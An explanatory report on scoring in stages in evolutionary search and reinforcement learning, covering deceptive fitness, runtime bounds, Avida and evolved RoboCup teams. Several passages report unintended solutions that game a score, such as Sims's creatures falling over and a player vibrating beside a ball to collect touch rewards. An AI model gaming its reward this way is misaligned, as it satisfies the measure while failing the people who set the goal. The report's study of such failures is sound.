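# Scoring in stages: how evolutionary search is guided toward a target, and how it finds unintended solutions

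## How a search uses a score

Evolutionary search is a way of designing things by computer without specifying the design. A program keeps a collection of candidates, such as robot controllers, circuits or pieces of code, and tests and scores each one. It then makes new candidates by copying the better-scoring ones with small random changes. After enough rounds, the candidates may do something that nobody involved knew how to program by hand. Reinforcement learning has the same purpose but uses a different procedure, in which a program acts in an environment, collects numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them.

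Both methods depend on what the designer chooses to score. If only the finished result earns points, and the result is hard to reach, every early candidate may score zero, leaving the search no basis for choosing among them. Designers therefore often give points for steps along the way. This sometimes works, but sometimes the candidates become good at the step and never reach the result. For example, circuits that were meant to become oscillators earned points for producing any output signal, and they became radio receivers instead.

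### One generation

Evolution needs very little to get going. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand anecdotes from the field, name replication, variation and selection as sufficient in any medium. In a computer, replication means copying a data structure and variation means randomly changing some of its entries. Selection needs a criterion, and in engineering work the designer supplies one: the *fitness function*, the rule that gives each candidate its score. (Some artificial-life experiments do without one. Digital organisms compete for memory or processor time, and the ones that copy themselves fastest spread. Nobody is aiming at anything in particular there.)

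In a small invented example, a robot has two light sensors, left and right, and two wheels, each with its own motor. It should drive to a lamp, a task so common in evolutionary robotics that Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008) treat it as typical of the field's difficulty in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*. A controller consists of four numbers, which set how strongly each sensor drives each wheel. Every controller gets two trials, one with the lamp to the left and one with it to the right. Its score is how many centimetres closer to the lamp the robot ends up, averaged over the two trials, with zero for a trial in which the robot moves away. The first population of controllers is random.

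| Controller | Left sensor to left wheel | Left sensor to right wheel | Right sensor to left wheel | Right sensor to right wheel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 20 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 18 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 5 |

The robot turns left when its right wheel runs faster, so a good controller has crossed wiring, with the left sensor driving the right wheel and the right sensor driving the left. A has this backwards and steers away from the lamp. B has only the left sensor wired correctly, so it curves toward a lamp on its left but not toward one on its right. C has only the right sensor wired correctly, so it curves toward a lamp on its right but not toward one on its left. D has the correct wiring on both sides, but it is so weak that the robot barely moves.

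*Selection* now keeps B and C as parents and discards A and D. Because selection acts on scores, it discards D for its score of 5, even though D is arguably the best design in the table and would solve the task if its numbers were multiplied by eight.

*Crossover* combines the parents. One child takes its first two numbers from B and its last two from C, which gives 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.1. *Mutation* then changes a random entry, say the 0.7 to 0.8. This child has strong crossed wiring on both sides and will drive toward the lamp wherever the lamp stands. Its sibling gets the first half of C and the second half of B, neither of which is useful, and will probably be eliminated in the next round. The program makes enough children to fill the population, tests them all, and repeats the process. Each round is called a generation, and a typical run has many.

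The scoring rule is the only part of this loop that concerns lamps. Selection works only by comparing scores, so if B, C and D had scored zero like A, the program could only have picked parents at random. Researchers call this the *bootstrap problem*.

### The same robot in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning divides the robot's trial into time steps. At each step, the robot is in some *state*, here its position and heading relative to the lamp, and takes an *action*, here a pair of wheel speeds. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number. The *policy* is the rule that leads from states to actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as a probability distribution over actions for each state, so a policy may be partly random, but in the lamp example it is just the four numbers.

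The learner tries to maximise the *return*, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less. In the notation of *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2014), the return from time $t$ is

$$R_{(t)} = r_{(t+1)} + \gamma r_{(t+2)} + \gamma^2 r_{(t+3)} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1. A smaller $\gamma$ puts more weight on immediate rewards.

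Discounting makes early rewards count for more than late ones, by a margin that is easy to underestimate. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the lamp and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, arriving on the tenth step is worth $0.9^9$, about 0.39, at the start of the trial. Arriving on the fiftieth step is worth $0.9^{49}$, about 0.006. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same late arrival is worth 0.61. Under the lower discount factor, a reward of just 0.01 for facing the lamp on the first step would therefore add more to the return than reaching it on the fiftieth step.

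*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that the agent does not know at first which actions bring reward and has to find out by trying them. The random first population is in the same position. If no trial ends at the lamp, the returns are all zero and there is nothing to learn from.

The terms of evolutionary search translate almost directly into those of reinforcement learning. A candidate is a policy, and its fitness is its return. In *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the genome is the list of a neural network's weights, and the fitness is the mean return over several episodes, where an episode is one complete trial. Salimans, Ho and colleagues had already shown in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that this approach could work at scale. With 1,440 parallel workers, they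 trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. On Atari games, with about the same amount of computation, their method did better than the published results of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on 23 games and worse on 28.

Salimans and colleagues used an evolutionary search that receives only the total reward from each episode. Many reinforcement learning algorithms also use the reward at each step, so they can connect a reward with the actions just before it. If a robot earns a bonus for turning to face the lamp, these algorithms receive the bonus at that step, whereas the evolutionary search receives it as a few extra points in the total at the end.

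### Target, score and intermediate signal

The *target* is what the designer wants the search to produce, whether or not anyone measures it well. For the lamp robot, it might be a controller that finds the lamp in any ordinary room. The *score* is the number the program computes, which in this example was centimetres gained in two trials on an open floor. Lehman and colleagues report that experimenters often overestimate how well their score reflects their target.

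In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted creatures that could move across land, so he scored each one by its average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they fell over. A tall body can move fast for a short time by falling, and some of the creatures added a somersault to get further. To prevent this, Sims let each creature settle before he began measuring. The falling creatures are an example of an *unintended solution*, which scores well without doing what the designer wanted.

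Sims gave no reward for steps in that experiment. He was trying to score locomotion itself and measured it badly. Scoring in stages adds an *intermediate signal*, which is something measurable, short of the target, that the designer expects to appear on the way to it. The points a candidate gets for an intermediate signal are a *stage reward*.

For light-seeking, Nelson and colleagues describe a fitness function that gives points for reaching the light by any means and further points for time spent pointing toward it. Pointing toward the light is an intermediate signal based on a guess about how a robot should get there, and they note that the guess may be poor in a complex environment. They make the same objection to scoring closeness to the light, although that seems to assume less. In a building full of corridors, a robot separated from the lamp only by a wall is very close in a straight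 line but may still have a long drive ahead. A score can even rise as candidates move away from the target, which is known as *deception*.

By this standard, the invented example also uses an intermediate signal, since its score counts centimetres gained and not arrival. This does no harm on an open floor, but it would matter if a wall were in the way.

A badly measured target and a misplaced stage reward need different repairs. Sims had the first problem and could fix his measurement. A stage reward can go wrong even when the measurement is accurate. For example, the sensors may correctly register that the robot is facing the lamp, but the robot stays where it is.

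### Staged scoring and staged tasks

*Staged scoring* rewards intermediate stages first and gives the target most of the weight later in the run, or at higher scores. In the version that Nelson and colleagues call "functional incremental", the designer first selects for a simple ability and, once the population has it, changes the fitness function to select for something harder. The lamp robot could score points for turning toward the lamp during the first thirty generations, for getting closer after that, and finally only for reaching it. A designer can also put the stages into one fixed rule, with at most 10 points for facing the lamp and 100 for reaching it, so that any controller that reaches the lamp outranks every controller that does not.

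*Staged tasks* keep the same score but make the task harder step by step. The score is always whether the robot reached the lamp. At first the lamp is ten centimetres in front of the robot, where even a random controller may reach it by chance. Later it is a metre away, and then behind a wall. The survey's term for this is "environmental incremental" evolution.

Nelson and colleagues sort fitness functions by how much of the designer's prior knowledge about the solution goes into them. They rate this as moderate to high for staged scoring, moderate for staged tasks, and very low for scoring based only on success or failure. They object to staged scoring mainly because the designer has to specify the path of the search as well as its end, with no guarantee that anyone can do this for a hard task. The result may then be a refined version of the designer's own strategy. They thought staged tasks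 might constrain a search less, but few groups had tried the method by 2008, and in the peg-collecting experiment they discuss, it was unclear how much the choice of environments had shaped the final controllers.

In reinforcement learning, adding rewards for progress to the task's own reward is usually called *reward shaping*. By analogy, "fitness shaping" can mean adding stage rewards to a fitness function. The phrase also has an unrelated meaning in evolution strategies, a branch of evolutionary search that mostly works on lists of real numbers. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) uses it to mean replacing each candidate's raw score with a weight that depends only on its rank. With the paper's formula, the four controllers in the table would get weights of 0.48 for B, 0.02 for C, and −0.25 each for D and A. If B had scored 2,000 instead of 20, the weights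 would be the same.

Ranking protects the search from extreme scores. Salimans and colleagues found that it also made their runs less likely to get stuck early on a mediocre solution. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (Ackermann and Peluchetti, 2026) still uses the phrase for transformations of this kind. But ranking doesn't add points for steps toward the target or change the order of the candidates. The rest of this report does not use the phrase in this rank-based sense.

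Stage rewards are used because they move some candidates ahead of others. Suppose the lamp robot gets 1 point for every second it faces the lamp and 50 points for reaching it, in a trial that lasts 60 seconds or until arrival. A robot that turns to the lamp at once and then stays put gets nearly 60 points, while one that drives straight there in five seconds gets 55. If facing the lamp earns only a tenth of a point per second, the same robots get about 6 and 50.5 points, so the one that reaches the lamp ranks higher. When does rewarding a step help a search reach the target, and when does the step replace the target?

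## Why scoring only the target often fails

Rewarding only the target is the surest way to keep the search from pursuing an intermediate step in place of the target. This works for an easy target, but it makes the search for a hard one so much longer that designers accept the risks of stage rewards.

### Flat scores and misleading scores

In the bootstrap problem, every candidate that the search is likely to produce early on gets the same score. Suppose a designer scores circuits only on whether they oscillate. A circuit that is one component short of oscillating gets zero, and so does one with no working connection between its parts.

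A score can also be deceptive, meaning that over some range of candidates, those further from the target score higher, so selection moves the population away from it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. To get free, the wearer has to push the fingers together first. Pulling them apart right away seems more direct but doesn't work, and a score for how far apart the fingers are would penalise pushing them together.

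In an evolutionary search, a candidate's distance from the target is the number of changes it still needs. The robot behind the wall is physically close to the lamp, but its controller may need many mutations before it finds the way round. Jones and Forrest (1995), as described by Lehman and Stanley, proposed judging how hard a problem is by how well fitness tracks the real distance to the goal. A flat score is unrelated to that distance, and a deceptive score improves as the distance grows.

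Researchers have used the word "deception" in several senses. Under Goldberg's original 1987 definition, which concerned crossover, a problem was deceptive if combining good small pieces did not lead to the best whole. Lehman and Stanley apply the word to any problem in which a reasonable evolutionary search fails to reach its objective in a reasonable time, which would include many problems with flat scores. The narrower sense, which excludes flat scores, is more useful to designers because they can fix a flat score by adding a signal, but must replace the signal that a deceptive score already has.

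### What each kind of score costs

The two faults also lengthen the search by very different amounts, which mathematicians have calculated for a very simple search. Let the target be a string of $n$ ones. The search holds a single string of $n$ bits, random at first. In each trial it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability $1/n$ (so one bit flips on average), and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. This is the "(1+1) evolutionary algorithm", with one parent and one child. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014) traces the study of this algorithm to the early 1990s, when researchers turned to it because fuller versions of evolutionary search were hard to analyse.

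Suppose first that every correct bit earns a point, and that the current string has $s$ wrong bits. A trial improves the string if it flips one wrong bit and leaves everything else alone. For any particular wrong bit, the chance of this is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1} \ge \frac{1}{en}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. Since any of the $s$ wrong bits will do, the chance of an improvement is at least $s/(en)$, an estimate that *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) also uses in its proof. The average wait for an improvement is then at most $en/s$ trials. Adding up the waits as $s$ falls from $n$ to 1 gives

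$$en\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right) \approx en\ln n$$

For 30 bits, $en\ln n$ is about 280 trials, which is a little high for so short a string. Including the smaller terms given in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) brings the average to about 226. Progress slows as fewer wrong bits remain. With 15 wrong bits, about one trial in four brings an improvement, but with a single wrong bit only one in 80 does, so the last bit takes more than a third of the total time.

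Correct bits don't all have to earn the same number of points. An early technical report, *On the Analysis of the (1 + 1) Evolutionary Algorithm*, proves that the search time stays of the order of $n\ln n$ when each bit has its own fixed weight. A designer who gives ten points for one correct bit and one point for another therefore loses little, as long as no correct bit lowers the score. This is reassuring for stage rewards, since nobody knows how much each step is worth. But the proof applies only when the bits contribute independently. The same report describes a score with a single peak on which the search takes exponentially long, which several other researchers had not expected. In *long path* problems, which Hwang and colleagues also mention, a small change can always improve the score, but the chain of improvements may pass through an enormous number of strings.

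If only the full string earns a point, every child ties with its parent and replaces it, so the string changes at random until it hits the target. After a while it is about equally likely to be any of the $2^n$ possible strings, so the search takes on the order of $2^n$ trials, or about a billion for 30 bits. Doerr (2020), in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*, cites a more precise result by Garnier, Kallel and Schoenauer, in which the average approaches $2^n/(1-1/e)$, or about 1.7 billion trials for 30 bits. The extra factor arises because about $1/e$ of the children are exact copies of their parents and test nothing new.

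Accepting ties helps a great deal here. If the search kept only children that scored strictly better, it would stay at its starting string until a single trial produced the target. With 15 wrong bits at the start, the chance of that is less than one in $10^{22}$ per trial.

In the deceptive case, every wrong bit earns a point, but the full string of ones still earns the highest score. The target is scored correctly, but the scores of the other strings lead the search away from it. The search now collects zeros as efficiently as it collected ones before, and after a few hundred trials it reaches the string of all zeros. Any child with some ones and some zeros scores lower, so the search rejects it. The only acceptable change is to flip all $n$ bits in one trial, which has a probability of $1/n^n$, so the expected wait is of the order of $n^n$ trials.

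Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2002) proved in *On the analysis of the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm* that such a trap takes this long and that no score can make this search take longer. In Doerr's account of their argument, every string has at least a $1/n^n$ chance of becoming the target in the next trial, so the average wait is at most $n^n$ trials.

| What earns points | Expected trials, roughly | For 30 bits | At a million trials a second |
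|---|---|---|---|
| Every correct bit | $en\ln n$ | 280 | under a millisecond |
| Only the full string | $2^n$ | 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| Every wrong bit, with the most points for the full string | $n^n$ | $2 \times 10^{44}$ | $6.5 \times 10^{30}$ years |

A misleading score is therefore worse than one that gives no guidance. The search takes more than $10^{35}$ times as long when wrong bits earn points as when only the full string does. The whole increase comes from following the score. Hwang and colleagues note that trying every string of $n$ bits finds the best one within $2^n$ trials, whatever the score.

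### How bad a signal has to be

The trap is an extreme case, and most real scores are partly right. Suppose each correct bit raises the score until only $k$ bits are wrong. Each further correct bit then lowers it, except that the fully correct string scores highest. The search quickly reaches the point where $k$ bits are wrong, and then has to flip all $k$ in a single trial. Droste and colleagues showed that this takes on the order of $n^k$ trials.

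For 30 bits, crossing a gap of two takes about 2,300 trials, and a gap of three takes about 67,000. Both are far fewer than the billion or more needed when the score gives no signal. A gap of six takes about 1.6 billion trials, so the signal no longer helps, and a gap of seven takes 48 billion. A designer can therefore use a signal that is wrong for the last two or three steps, though the search will be much slower.

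The figure of $n^n$ also depends on how the search makes its changes. Doerr lists variants with a lower worst case, including one by Jansen and Wegener that cycles through higher and lower mutation rates. For any score, it needs at most on the order of $4^n\log_2 n$ trials, which is about $6 \times 10^{18}$ for 30 bits. That is still too many for most purposes, but far fewer than the $2 \times 10^{44}$ given by $n^n$.

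For long enough strings, random errors in a score that leads toward the target do less harm than an accurately measured score that leads away from it. Doerr proved that if correcting a bit never lowers the true score, the search needs at most exponential time (a constant to the power of $n$), even when errors affect most of the measurements.

Mathematicians built the trap to be difficult, but ordinary problems can be difficult in a similar way. Doerr gives the example of dividing jobs between machines so that the last machine finishes as early as possible. Witt showed in 2005 that the same search can take $n$ to a power proportional to $n$ on the worst sets of jobs. Researchers disagree about how common such cases are. According to Lehman and Stanley, some researchers thought the field had overrated deception, while Whitley concluded in 1991 that the only challenging problems are those with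 some deception.

### Simpler functions as steps in Avida

In the bit-string example, somebody already knows the answer and can count the wrong bits. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested how much intermediate steps help evolution reach a target that needs many parts working together. The experiment used Avida, a software platform in which programs called digital organisms copy themselves with occasional errors. The population has a fixed size, and the fastest copiers spread.

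An organism uses energy to run instructions and can get more by performing a logic function. To do this, it reads one or two strings of 32 bits and must output the correct answer in all 32 positions. The most complex of the nine functions, EQU (short for "equals"), outputs a 1 wherever two input strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Only one of the 26 available instructions, nand, performs logic. It returns 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise returns 1. EQU requires at least five nand operations with the right inputs and outputs in between, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

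The rewards grew with difficulty. NOT and NAND, which take one nand operation each, doubled an organism's energy supply. Functions that take two operations multiplied it by 4, those that take three by 8, those that take four by 16, and EQU by 32. An organism could earn each reward only once in its life, so repeating an easy function brought no further energy.

Each population began with 3,600 identical organisms of 50 instructions. Fifteen of the instructions handled copying and the other 35 did nothing. No single mutation could give this ancestor even the simplest function. The researchers ran each population long enough for nearly 16,000 generations at the ancestor's speed and varied which functions earned a reward.

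| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and six or seven of the eight simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tested an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million for those rewarded for all nine functions. Both numbers are tiny next to the roughly $5.6 \times 10^{70}$ possible programs of 50 instructions. The 50 failures with only EQU rewarded rule out a success rate anywhere near the 46% seen with all the rewards, but they don't prove that EQU was out of reach. If each population had a 5% chance of success, all 50 would still fail about 8% of the time.

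Lenski and colleagues then analyzed the first organism to perform EQU in one of the 23 successful populations. It had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 were also needed for simpler functions. This suggests that rewarding simpler functions with energy helped because selection kept their instructions working. A single mutation could then turn those instructions into EQU. When only EQU was rewarded, selection did not protect a partial set of the necessary instructions from further mutations.

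The score in those populations was not perfectly flat, though, because programs still competed to copy themselves quickly. They tended to have smaller genomes and shorter generations. In the populations that did evolve EQU, genomes had mostly grown longer before they evolved it. Selection for fast copying may therefore have led programs somewhat away from the target, adding to the effect of the missing rewards. The experiment was not designed to separate the two effects.

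### Steps that lowered fitness

Even with all nine rewards, fitness did not rise steadily on the way to EQU. In the population that the researchers followed most closely, EQU appeared after 111 steps, where a step is a generation in which an offspring differed from its parent. Forty-five steps raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3%, but two cut it by more than half.

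One of those two mutations came immediately before the one that produced EQU. It destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, and only two organisms ever had the resulting genome. To test whether EQU depended on this harmful mutation or the lineage had merely survived it, the researchers reversed it in the organism that could now perform EQU. The organism lost EQU, which showed that the mutation had been necessary. They checked the other populations in the same way. In five of the 23, the mutation immediately before EQU had been harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it.

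These three populations crossed a small gap of the kind described above, where the score falls before it rises. The bit-string search could have crossed it only by making both changes at once, because it rejects every child that scores worse than its parent. In Avida, the changes can happen one at a time, because a less fit organism can live long enough to leave a few offspring.

The final step also often involved losing a function. Of the 23 mutations that produced EQU, 20 destroyed at least one simpler function, and 20 would have lowered fitness if EQU had not been rewarded. In the population described above, the organism lost AND, which had multiplied its energy supply by 4, and gained EQU, which multiplied it by 32, so its energy supply still rose eightfold. If EQU had only doubled the energy supply, the same mutation would have halved it, and selection would have favoured the organisms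 that kept AND. Rewards for intermediate stages can help a population build the target, but they can also keep it from reaching the target if the target's own reward is too small by comparison.

### Did the experimenters choose the steps?

A sceptic can object that the result was built in, because the researchers knew that EQU is made up of nand operations and rewarded other functions that are made of them too. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" and replied that evolutionary theory requires complex features to arise from simpler ones that were useful in their own right. That is a fair answer because they were asking whether selection could build a complex feature when such simpler functions existed, and they found that it could.

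They also assumed less about the route than the objection implies, because the nine functions were not hand-picked to lead to EQU. They included every one- and two-input logic function except ECHO, which needs no nand operations. The researchers tried every way of withdrawing the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions, and at least one population still evolved EQU each time. The overall success rate fell from 46% to 34%, a difference that could be due to chance. So someone designing a similar search would not need to know exactly which steps matter, as long as enough useful ones are rewarded.

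The objection still has force for an engineer, though. Logic functions are easy to arrange in stages, because the number of nand operations ranks them by difficulty and the harder ones can reuse parts of the easier ones. A walking robot or an oscillator has no such ranked list of steps. Lehman and Stanley argue that the useful steps toward an ambitious target may be difficult or impossible to identify in advance, which is part of their case for novelty search, which rewards new behaviour and ignores the target. The Avida researchers withdrew useful rewards, but they never tested the mistake an engineer is most likely to make, which is adding a reward for a function that leads away from the target (in their case, EQU).

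## Ways of scoring in stages

The harm from a badly chosen stage reward depends partly on how the designer combines it with the score for the target. In Avida the rewards were multiplied together, so an organism that performed EQU could still double its energy supply by also performing NOT. Other rules give a candidate that has reached the target less reward for an early step, and some give it none.

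### Four rules for the same robot

Suppose each trial of the lamp robot lasts 60 seconds, or until the robot reaches the lamp. The designer uses $f$, the fraction of the trial the robot spends facing the lamp, as an intermediate signal. The designer measures the target with $T$, which is 100 minus the number of seconds the robot takes to reach the lamp, or 0 if it never reaches it.

A *weighted sum* multiplies each signal by a fixed weight and adds the results:

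$$F = w_f f + w_T T$$

Each additional signal adds a term. The intermediate signal keeps its full value for the whole search, so even at the end, a robot that already reaches the lamp can gain up to $w_f$ points by facing it all the way. Selection will favour a slower robot if it gains more from facing the lamp than it loses by arriving late.

An *ordered score* compares candidates on the target first and uses the intermediate signal only to separate candidates that tie. Dictionaries order words in the same way, by the first letter and then by the second, so researchers also call this a lexical or lexicographic order. A designer who needs a single number can give each item its own decimal place. If the program counts arrival times in whole seconds, then

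$$F = T + 0.9f$$

is enough, because the most that $f$ can add is less than the smallest possible difference in $T$. At the end of the search, facing the lamp can only break ties.

A *filter* is a test that a candidate must pass before it can take the next one. If the program measures $f$ below some threshold, say 0.5, it stops testing the candidate and gives it the worst possible score. Otherwise it scores the candidate on $T$. Robots gain nothing by exceeding the threshold, but they must meet it throughout the search, even if they have found a way to reach the lamp without facing it.

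The last rule *switches the stage reward off* as soon as a candidate earns any points for the target:

$$F = \begin{cases} T & \text{if } T > 0 \\ f - 1 & \text{if } T = 0 \end{cases}$$

Since $f - 1$ is never above zero, every robot that arrives outranks every robot that doesn't. A robot that arrives gains nothing from facing the lamp, so it can stop doing so.

The rules can rank the same three robots differently. One robot turns to face the lamp but stays where it is, one drives into the lamp backwards in 20 seconds, and one drives to it forwards in 25.

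| Rule | Turns and stays ($f=1$, $T=0$) | Backwards in 20 s ($f=0$, $T=80$) | Forwards in 25 s ($f=1$, $T=75$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $10f + T$ | 10 | 80 | 85 |
| Weighted sum, $100f + T$ | 100 | 80 | 175 |
| Ordered score, $T + 0.9f$ | 0.9 | 80 | 75.9 |
| Filter at $f = 0.5$, then $T$ | 0 | worst possible | 75 |
| Stage reward switched off | 0 | 80 | 75 |

If the designer wants the fastest arrival, the robot that drives backwards is the best of the three. Only the ordered score and the switched-off reward rank it first. The lighter weighted sum ranks the robot that faces forwards above it, the heavier one ranks even the stationary robot above it, and the filter eliminates it.

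These differences appear only after some robot has reached the lamp. Before that, $T$ is zero for every robot, so under a weighted sum, an ordered score or a switched-off reward, $f$ alone decides which robots have offspring. If selection goes by rank, a lead of 0.01 in $f$ counts as much as a lead of 100. A population can therefore fill up with robots that turn and stay, however many points the designer awards for arriving. The filter, by contrast, only separates robots that pass from robots that fail, and gives no further guidance among those that pass.

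### Team Darwin United

David Andre and Astro Teller combined an ordered score with filters to evolve a football team for the simulator league of RoboCup-98, an international robot football competition. Other researchers had called it futile to learn intelligent play directly from the simulator's basic commands, and Andre and Teller wanted to show that evolution could do it (*Evolving Team Darwin United*, 1999).

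Each candidate was a team of eleven programs, one per player. Every 100 milliseconds, a player's program chose to turn, dash or kick. All eleven could call the same eight subroutines, which also evolved. In a longer version of the paper, written before the competition, Andre and Teller explain that they did not simply count goals because an unskilled team is very unlikely to score even once.

They scored six items instead. Lower scores were better, and the items run here from least to most important.

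| Item | How a player's value came about | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Getting near the ball | Distance at which the player saw the ball after moving, divided by its distance at the start | 0 to 0.001 |
| Kicking the ball | Started halfway; fell when the player kicked the ball and saw it roll out of kicking range, rose when it passed up chances to kick | 0 to 0.01 |
| Sides | Average position of the ball, from the opponents' goal (0) to the team's own goal (1) | 0 to 0.1 |
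| Being "alive" | Penalty unless the player turned at least once and ran forward at least once | 0 or 1 |
| Scoring a goal | One point off for each goal, up to ten | 0 to −10 |
| Winning the game | 10 for a win, 30 for a tie, 40 for a loss | 10 to 40 |

The filters were three games of increasing difficulty. A team first had to score on an empty field within 30 seconds. It took some evolution before teams could do this, because early ones shot out of bounds or toward their own goal. Next, a team had to score against "kicking posts", hand-coded players that stayed in place, turned to face the ball and kicked it upfield whenever it came close. Finally, it had to score at least one goal against the Humboldt University team that had won RoboCup in 1997. Teams that passed all three filters played three more games against each other.

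A team's total was its average over all the games, and it got the worst possible score for any game it had not qualified to play. Two teams that failed on the empty field therefore had the same score for every later game, and only the small items from the first game could separate them. The filters kept teams that failed to qualify from using more computing time, while the ordered score still ranked those teams by how close they came to the ball and whether they kicked it.

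Stage rewards alone were not enough to get the search going, though. Evolution was very slow to find a reliable way of running to the ball and kicking it, so Andre and Teller wrote simple subroutines for both and put them into the first generation. This took them about two hours, and evolution could still change the subroutines.

At the competition, Darwin United won one game, lost one and drew one, and 17 teams placed above it. It drew with the eventual winner of its group, which it held off with an offside trap that had evolved in games against the 1997 champions. This is a respectable result for a team that learned most of its play from basic commands, and it shows that staged scoring of this kind can produce competent players. It is harder to say how much the scoring contributed, because Andre and Teller report no run without the small items, the filters or the hand-written subroutines.

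### How strict the order was

Andre and Teller claim that each item on their list outweighs all the earlier ones combined. They stress that, as a result, once a team has learned to score goals, the small items have no appreciable effect and the team is free to evolve its own style of play.

The claim is not quite true for these numbers. A team that loses but scores ten goals gets $40 - 10 = 30$ points, the same as a team that draws without scoring. Goals, supposedly the less important item, have made up the whole difference between a loss and a draw, so the ranking depends on the smaller items. The losing team ranks higher if it kept the ball further upfield. A penalty of 42 for a loss would have prevented this, since the items below goals add at most 1.111 to the goalless team's score.

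A win always beats a tie within a single game, because the worst win scores far below 20 points and the best tie scores 20. But the total is an average over games, and averaging can reverse the order again. A team that wins one tournament game 1–0 and loses the other two without scoring gets 9, 40 and 40, an average of 29.7. A team that draws all three games 1–1 averages 29, so it ranks higher without winning a game.

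The order also fails lower in the list, where the items vary continuously. "Sides" is sure to decide the ranking only when two teams' values differ by more than 0.11. It can contribute up to 0.1 to the score, and the two items below it can contribute up to 0.011 together. Suppose one team keeps the ball a little further upfield, so that the two values are 0.45 and 0.50. After scaling, its advantage is only 0.005, and the other team can overcome that by kicking the ball more often. Giving each item its own decimal place produces a strict order only if the items move in whole steps, as the lamp robot's arrival times did.

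In practice these faults probably mattered little. A ten-goal loss would happen only in a very odd game in which the opponents scored at least eleven. For two teams whose players all move, the small items can make a difference of at most 0.111, while a goal is worth a full point. Andre and Teller's conclusion is therefore close to right, even though their ordering is not strict. The small items still served as tie-breakers, so two teams that both won 2–0 would have been ranked by where the ball had been.

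### The vibrating players

In one of the best-known stories about stage rewards, a football player that was rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate, so as to touch it as often as possible. The usual source is a 1999 paper on reward shaping by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, which credits the story to a personal communication from Andre and Teller. It has since entered teaching material, such as 2024 lecture slides from Brown University, which use a robot footballer rewarded for getting the ball to show how shaping fails. The accumulated reward for touching the ball can outweigh the reward the designer cares about.

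The arithmetic makes the story plausible. A player that acts ten times a second and touches the ball on every other action makes 300 touches a minute. If each touch is worth a hundredth of a goal, standing by the ball and tapping it earns the same score as three goals a minute.

Neither version of the team paper mentions vibrating players, however, and the scoring rules in them would not have encouraged any. The kicking item improved only if the ball rolled out of kicking range, so tapping it on the spot scored nothing. The item was also capped, and its whole range was worth a hundredth of a goal. Andre and Teller do not say why they required the ball to roll away. They may have added the condition after an earlier team learned to vibrate, but the story could equally come from a separate experiment. The vibrating player is best treated as a second-hand report about a plain reward per touch,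 not as a finding about the team that played at RoboCup-98.

### A stage reward that switches off

In Darwin United's score, the small items served only as tie-breakers. Andrew Nelson tried to remove the early signal altogether. In *Evolution of Complex Autonomous Robot Behaviors using Competitive Fitness*, Nelson, Grant and colleagues evolved neural networks to play Capture the Flag in a maze. Two teams of robots each had a stationary goal object, and the first robot to come within range of the opponents' goal won the game for its team.

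The researchers wanted winning to be the only thing that counted, because any finer score would build in their own ideas about how to play. But the random networks of the first generation never won, which is the bootstrap problem. They therefore wrote a fitness function with two modes, which amounts to

$$F = \begin{cases} W & \text{if } W > 0 \\ -\alpha \max(0,\, D - d) - s - m & \text{if } W = 0 \end{cases}$$

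Each controller played two games per generation, and $W$ is 3 points for two wins, 1 for a win and a draw, 0.5 for a win and a loss, and 0 without a win. In the second line, $d$ is how far the team's best robot travelled, $D$ is half the length of the training maze, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty for falling short. $s$ is a penalty for getting stuck, and $m$ is a penalty for sending the motors commands outside their range.

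A controller that moves clumsily but wins one game by luck scores 0.5, while one that drives smoothly through the maze but never wins scores at most 0. Defending doesn't raise the score of a controller that can't yet win, because two draws score no better than two losses. If a controller wins one game, drawing the other instead of losing it raises its score from 0.5 to 1.

The early signal rewards movement, which assumes much less about good play than rewarding closeness to the ball, because a robot has to move to play the game at all. The reward stops increasing at the distance $D$, so driving farther doesn't improve the score. However, every controller that moves far enough without winning gets the same score of zero, and the population can progress further only because robots that roam a maze sometimes come across the goal.

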